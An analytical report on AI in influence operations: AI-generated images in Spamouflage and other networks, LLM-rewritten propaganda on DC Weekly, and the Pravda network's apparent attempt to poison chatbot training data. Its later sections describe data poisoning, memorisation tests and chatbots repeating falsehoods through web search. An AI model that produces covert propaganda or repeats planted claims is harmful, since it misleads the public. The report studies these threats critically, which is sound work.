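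Meta and OpenAI attributed the earlier accounts to STOIC, but the evidence that a government paid the firm comes from journalists and an Israeli watchdog, FakeReporter. *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), a New York Times report republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, cites documents and officials involved in the effort. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) gives the reported payment as $2 million from Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs. FakeReporter found the firm's internet domain in the source code of several campaign websites. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the allegations, and STOIC did not answer NPR's questions.

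The more realistic portraits did not bring the anti-Qatar network a large audience. Its two main hashtags received 289 and 66 mentions in April and May 2024, including the network's own posts.

Similar portraits also don't reliably show who is behind a network, because anyone can use the same image generator. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes other accounts that supported Israel. Some had portraits with the same smooth skin and perfect lighting, and one had a picture with "Trump" misspelled, but DFRLab says the network has no connection to STOIC.

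AI images can also serve a campaign without fooling anyone. After protests in Kenya in summer 2024, an influence operation spread AI-generated pictures of young demonstrators with Russian flags to discredit them. DFRLab doubts that the makers expected the pictures to pass for photographs. The pictures illustrated an accusation, as a political cartoon would.

### Spamouflage before and after AI images

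DFRLab's reports on Spamouflage, the China-linked network, focus more on AI images in posts than on AI faces on profiles. *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories*, published in July 2024, examines a network on X that spread rumours about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. Ten "content originators" wrote the posts, and 165 bot accounts amplified them over the preceding year. Most bots amplified a single originator. The busiest originator received 1,938 reposts and quote-posts from the bots.

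One originator's posts averaged 4,065 views, another's averaged 956, and a single post passed 44,000. Those numbers are not negligible, but most of the reposts came from bots, and a view does not show that a real person read the post.

DFRLab says the network "highly resembles" Spamouflage. It posted about familiar Spamouflage topics such as police brutality and gun violence, and it seemed to use accounts bought from dealers. One account posted technology news in 2011, then reactivated in April 2024 with Chinese political messages. The network also shared AI-generated images identical or similar to those of accounts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had attributed to Spamouflage. The identical images are more useful evidence than the similar ones, because image generators start from random noise and two people who type the same prompt will normally get different pictures. Exact copies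 therefore probably have a common source, but they don't prove a common operator, because anyone can save and repost a picture.

DFRLab does not treat all Chinese-language bots as state-run. *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) revisits a flood of spam that buried posts about protests in China in 2022. DFRLab believes the bots were trying to advertise services and buried the posts by coincidence, though many people suspected the Chinese government.

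The 2026 Tibetan exile elections allow a rough comparison over time. Before the parliamentary vote on April 26, DFRLab found ninety Facebook and thirteen Instagram profiles that portrayed the exile government as corrupt and manipulated. According to Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt*, Spamouflage accounts on the blogging site Tumblr published AI-generated articles against candidates in English and Tibetan at the same time.

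The images were better than those in the network's 2022 attacks on the exile leader Penpa Tsering, but almost none of the 2026 Facebook posts attracted organic engagement. Fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times without any visible response from real users. Exceptions included a post that started an active discussion in a Tibet-related group.

This suggests that crude pictures were not the network's main limitation, but the comparison is not a controlled test. DFRLab gives no engagement figures for 2022, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. The campaigns also differed. In 2022 the network praised the leader's predecessor and ran at least thirty-five accounts on X, while the 2026 posts exploited new disputes within the exile community. DFRLab also only infers that the network used no AI images in 2022.

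A post's reach may matter more than its image, since a better image can't make much difference if hardly anyone sees it. DFRLab suggests that the 2026 posts failed because they came from ordinary profiles with little reach instead of established pages. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need comparable accounts to post the same message with either AI-generated or ordinary images, chosen at random, and count the reactions of real users.

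Other networks with AI images have accumulated much larger totals. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) counts at least 16 million views and 681,000 likes for 212 accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. The accounts used AI in both posts and profile pictures. They published 8,514 posts, which averaged about 1,900 views each, so much of the total comes from the number of posts. The figures don't measure what the AI images contributed.

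In the Philippines, AI-generated images helped DFRLab connect Spamouflage's activity on Facebook and X. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) identifies fifty Spamouflage profiles in activists' comment sections. Shared hashtags connected these profiles to a wider Facebook network, which posted the same AI-generated images as Spamouflage accounts on X. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, had already found the X accounts. FDD (2026) describes one cluster that promoted protest hashtags against President Marcos and another that portrayed Japan's prime minister as corrupt and militaristic before an election.

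Spamouflage also tried to build communities in the Philippines. It took over a profile that administered a Facebook group from 2020, renamed the group "Philippines fact sharing" and posted a protest video there. Bots liked the video, but real users did not respond. Spamouflage evidently found it easier to obtain fake accounts than to attract an audience. In *#PuppetMaster*, Fulde-Hardy (2026) traces Facebook accounts that Spamouflage controlled to a seller she places in Bangladesh with high confidence.

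Such networks can do harm even with little organic engagement, by crowding out genuine conversation. Under one post by the League of Filipino Students, every visible comment in DFRLab's screenshot came from either Spamouflage or the domestic network that accused activists of supporting insurgents.

An explicit fake used for harassment can hurt the person it depicts without reaching a large audience. In *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*, RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign interference, describes a campaign in 2024 and 2025 that published private information about its targets and spread fully or partly AI-generated videos and explicit photographs. RRM Canada says the campaign also aimed to make the targets' social media accounts unusable.

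## Has AI helped these campaigns reach or persuade more people?

AI has helped some campaigns publish much more, but there is little evidence that it has won them more real readers. Researchers have rarely tested whether it changes anyone's mind, and it is easy to mistake a large view count for influence.

### Four measures of success

| Measure | What it counts | What DFRLab's data can show |
|---|---|---|
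| Output | Posts, videos, articles or websites that a campaign publishes | A minimum, since investigators count only what they find |
| Views | How often a platform displayed the material | The platform's own figure, which may include bots and people who scrolled past |
| Organic engagement | Reactions, comments and shares from real users outside the network | A rough estimate, because public totals mix real users with fake and paid accounts |
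| Changed beliefs | What people think or do differently because of the material | Nothing direct, since this takes a survey or an experiment |

DFRLab's case studies also rarely compare AI-made material with similar material made without AI, so they can't isolate AI's effect on any of these measures.

### Storm-1516's 149.5 million views

DFRLab counted 475 posts on X for fifteen of Storm-1516's campaigns against Armenia. Together they had more than 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions. An average post had about 315,000 views and 370 interactions, or roughly one interaction for every 850 views.

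The low interaction rate doesn't prove that the audience was fake, because most people who see a post don't react to it and DFRLab gives no comparable rate for ordinary political posts. But not all the interactions were organic. The busiest account in the wider investigation, @DangerousThinking, has averaged more than 325 posts a day since 2023, and almost 94 percent of its posts in 2026 were reposts of other accounts.

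More views also did not always mean more interactions. A story about Armenia handing over territory had the most views, 24.13 million, but averaged only 434 interactions per post. A fabricated story that Pashinyan's wife had an affair had about 7 million views but the highest average, 751 interactions per post.

Paid amplification makes the view counts harder to interpret, because views gained by paying an account with many followers to post a story don't show that the story spread on its merits. DFRLab suspects such payments in the Armenian campaigns but has not confirmed them. Besides the unconfirmed €100 offer, it cites a CNN report in which a pro-Trump X user claimed to receive $100 per post from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin figure. Both the user and Boikov had posted Storm-1516 content.

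The audience was also probably not mainly Armenian voters, since 91 percent of the posts were in English. DFRLab could identify a country for 224 posts, of which 118 came from accounts in the United States and 20 from the United Kingdom. An account's location doesn't reveal where its readers live, and some Armenians read English, but the total is a poor measure of how many voters saw the stories. DFRLab doesn't separate posts with AI-generated material from the rest, so its figures don't measure what AI added.

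Storm-1516 did publish in Armenian on its websites. In *Noise Without Effect*, a report for CheckFirst, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) counted 37,370 articles on 56 sites between November 1, 2025 and May 28, 2026. Almost 95 percent were duplicates, leaving about 1,900 distinct articles. One article appeared 837 times across 17 sites.

The sites contain unusually direct evidence that language models helped produce their articles, but the researchers give no readership figures. Six sites published a message that the software was waiting for text to rephrase. Nine sites published a total of 109 copies of another message, which said a text could not be rewritten because it was not a journalistic article. A human editor would probably have noticed these messages.

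Marinier and Châtelet also monitored what TikTok recommended to logged-out users in Paris who searched for Pashinyan's name. Most of the leading accounts used AI-generated videos, but using AI did not necessarily bring more views. The comparison is between different accounts and subjects, so it can't rule out an effect on a particular video.

Pashinyan won re-election on June 7, 2026. CheckFirst's *Noise without effect*, the summary of the same research, concludes from the result that the campaigns' impact "remained limited". That is reasonable if impact means defeating him, but the campaigns could have cost him votes without preventing his victory. CheckFirst did not survey voters or estimate how they would have voted without the campaigns. *Armenia's Election*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Kremlin as focused on his weakened mandate, though many things besides false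 stories can weaken a mandate.

There are also anecdotes of Armenians believing the stories. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the journalist Tatev Hovhannisyan described people repeating a fake BBC post claiming that France would send troops to support Pashinyan if he lost. Another interviewee said that opposition candidates had begun to spread Russian narratives. These accounts suggest that some stories reached ordinary conversation, but they don't show how many people believed them or whether AI was the reason.

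### AI-made news on YouTube

The largest audience figure in DFRLab's work on AI-generated media comes from a network that DFRLab does not link to any state. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, examines 26 channels in English and Russian with almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views.

The channels mixed real news with invented events. One video from January 2026 falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated presenters behind news desks. On at least one channel, the operators had left a language model's suggestions for further edits in the video descriptions.

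DFRLab infers coordination from near-identical videos, similar branding and simultaneous changes of subject. Several channels emphasised Armenia and Azerbaijan in summer 2025, then switched to Ukraine, and some later moved to Iran. These changes would be consistent with an operator looking for the conflict that attracted the most viewers. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels received any of the revenue.

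The total view count may overstate the reach of the AI content because it covers everything the channels have ever published. Some channels, the oldest from 2007, existed long before the network began its current activity in summer 2025. DFRLab thinks their operators may have converted them to AI content in 2025, but the report doesn't separate views from before and after the apparent conversion. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views, and the report doesn't give its opening date.

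Some videos reached millions of views, so AI-made political content can find an audience on YouTube, but others had fewer than ten views. When videos cost little to make, an operator can tolerate many failures because a few popular videos can make up for them. To measure the gain from AI, researchers would need each channel's views per video before and after it started using AI.

Shadow Play, an older network of at least thirty YouTube channels that praised China and criticised the West, used AI voice-overs and gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found little organic engagement behind those numbers in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika. Some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

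### More output, but not better distribution

*Cheap Tricks* reviews a range of AI-assisted operations, including Doppelganger, Operation Undercut and Spamouflage. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI helped operators produce more material faster, but quality stayed low and organic reach remained limited. Operators mostly used AI to increase output, whereas many researchers had expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated.

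The companies whose tools and platforms the operators use reached a similar view of the 2024 elections. Meta said AI's impact on those elections was "modest and limited in scope". Meta has an interest in that conclusion, but the low engagement that outside researchers observed supports it.

Graphika's evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers can review only operations that someone has detected, and crude campaigns are easier to detect than careful ones. Visible engagement can also miss people who read a story without reacting. Assessments of the CopyCop website network differ. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe its posts as receiving minimal engagement but also cite VIGINUM's judgement that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

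AI can also distort engagement figures. In June 2025 OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, an operation of likely Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments on them. Graphika later found accounts using this tactic to support contradictory political positions, which suggested a commercial operator with several clients. The accounts gained no traction beyond their own artificial amplification, though the number of comments under their posts would have suggested a discussion.

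### An experiment with real propaganda

The best evidence on persuasion concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, drew on a change in how the site produced articles. Until September 20, 2023, it copied them from other outlets almost word for word. From that date it used a language model to rewrite them, and one article included a notice naming OpenAI's GPT-3.

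The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out other internal changes, such as new staff or money.

They also examined whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. The researchers then calculated the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

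H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and an article divided equally among all 28 has the highest possible score. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, though Wack and colleagues call it almost twice as high. The score measures the site's range only indirectly, because it averages the mix of topics within individual articles. The change in the site's sources is better evidence that its range grew. It had relied on a few highly partisan outlets, but with AI it could draw on mainstream news and Russian state media and rewrite both with the slant it wanted.

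To test persuasion, the researchers ran a survey experiment:

1. They randomly selected ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Keeping to one subject prevented the change in topics from distorting the comparison.
2. They recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 880. Each person read material from only one of the two periods.
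3. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main claim from 1 to 5, and the credibility of the website on a similar scale.
4. The researchers compared agreement with a baseline measure for the same claims.

Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility hardly changed either, with an estimated difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time.

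AI let the site publish more without a detectable loss of persuasiveness, but it did not make the articles more persuasive. The older articles were copies of professionally written partisan journalism, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, so they set a fairly high standard. The survey measured agreement straight after reading, not whether it lasted. In *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025), Wack said that the findings do not apply to campaigns in other contexts, though he suspected they understate the impact of AI. The findings also concern a model that is now several generations old.

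The experiment is consistent with the low engagement elsewhere because its participants had agreed to read the articles, whereas most online propaganda first has to attract readers. Suppose a site publishes 10 articles a day, each article has 20 real readers, and 5 percent of them change their minds. The site persuades 10 people a day. If AI raises output to 24 articles and each still has 20 readers, the site persuades 24 people. But if the same 200 readings are spread over more articles, the number stays at 10.

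AI may also have helped DC Weekly indirectly. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine while it published more than a dozen carefully constructed false stories. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Their audiences gave the story more reach than the site could have gained by publishing more articles.

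### Propaganda in the training data

False stories can also reach readers through chatbots, if a developer trains the model on a copy or the chatbot finds one on the web while answering a question. Researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, aims to influence chatbots. Some call this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind the chatbots.

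DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The investigators took page addresses from the sitemap of the network's English-language site and checked which ones the archive had saved. The sitemap, a directory of pages for automated crawlers, makes the site easy to copy. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

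That is a steep increase, but each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages are equal to about 0.002 percent of a single release. They could matter more on subjects that few other sites cover, or in languages with less training material. Developers also filter and deduplicate the archive before training, so a page in the crawl may never be used to train a model.

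DFRLab tested whether a language model had memorised particular texts. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has not been trained to act as a chatbot. The investigators entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original wording.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most appeared after the model's December 2023 cutoff |
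| RT article with a false claim about US-Ukrainian biolabs | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word-for-word reproduction |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelganger site | Nearly 10,000 pages | No reproduction |
| News articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | No article text in the pages checked | No reproduction |
| Chinese state television press release linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost word-for-word reproduction |

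Common Crawl saved empty pages from the Glassbridge websites because a script loads the article text after the page opens, and the crawler doesn't run such scripts. The Doppelganger result shows that even thousands of readable pages may leave no detectable trace in a model.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The tests don't support that much certainty. They show that Llama memorised some state media texts, but a model that can complete an article from its opening won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when answering a question. DFRLab did not compare answers from models trained with and without the material.

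### What chatbots repeat

Audits of chatbot answers give a more direct measure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, put 13 questions about Kremlin falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. The researchers used eight separate instances of each chatbot, half in Manchester and half in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

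Almost all the citations followed questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute the citations more to these "data voids", or gaps in trustworthy information, than to deliberate grooming. The two explanations can overlap, since a network that publishes on every subject will fill many gaps whether or not it planned to.

More recent chatbots still made mistakes. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The testers asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google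 objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use.

A breaking story creates a data void almost by definition. On October 20, 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that shared it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516.

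The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Developers don't normally retrain a model within a day, so the tools probably picked up the accusation through live web search rather than from poisoned training data.

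Jessica Brandt, the article's author and a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots make a false claim seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they can spread it to a much larger audience than a social media post could. The claim about authority is plausible, though NewsGuard did not test whether users believed the answers. The claim about audience size needs usage data, and the article does not say how many people asked about Talarico or received the false reply. Brandt also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots or benefited from their mistakes without trying to.
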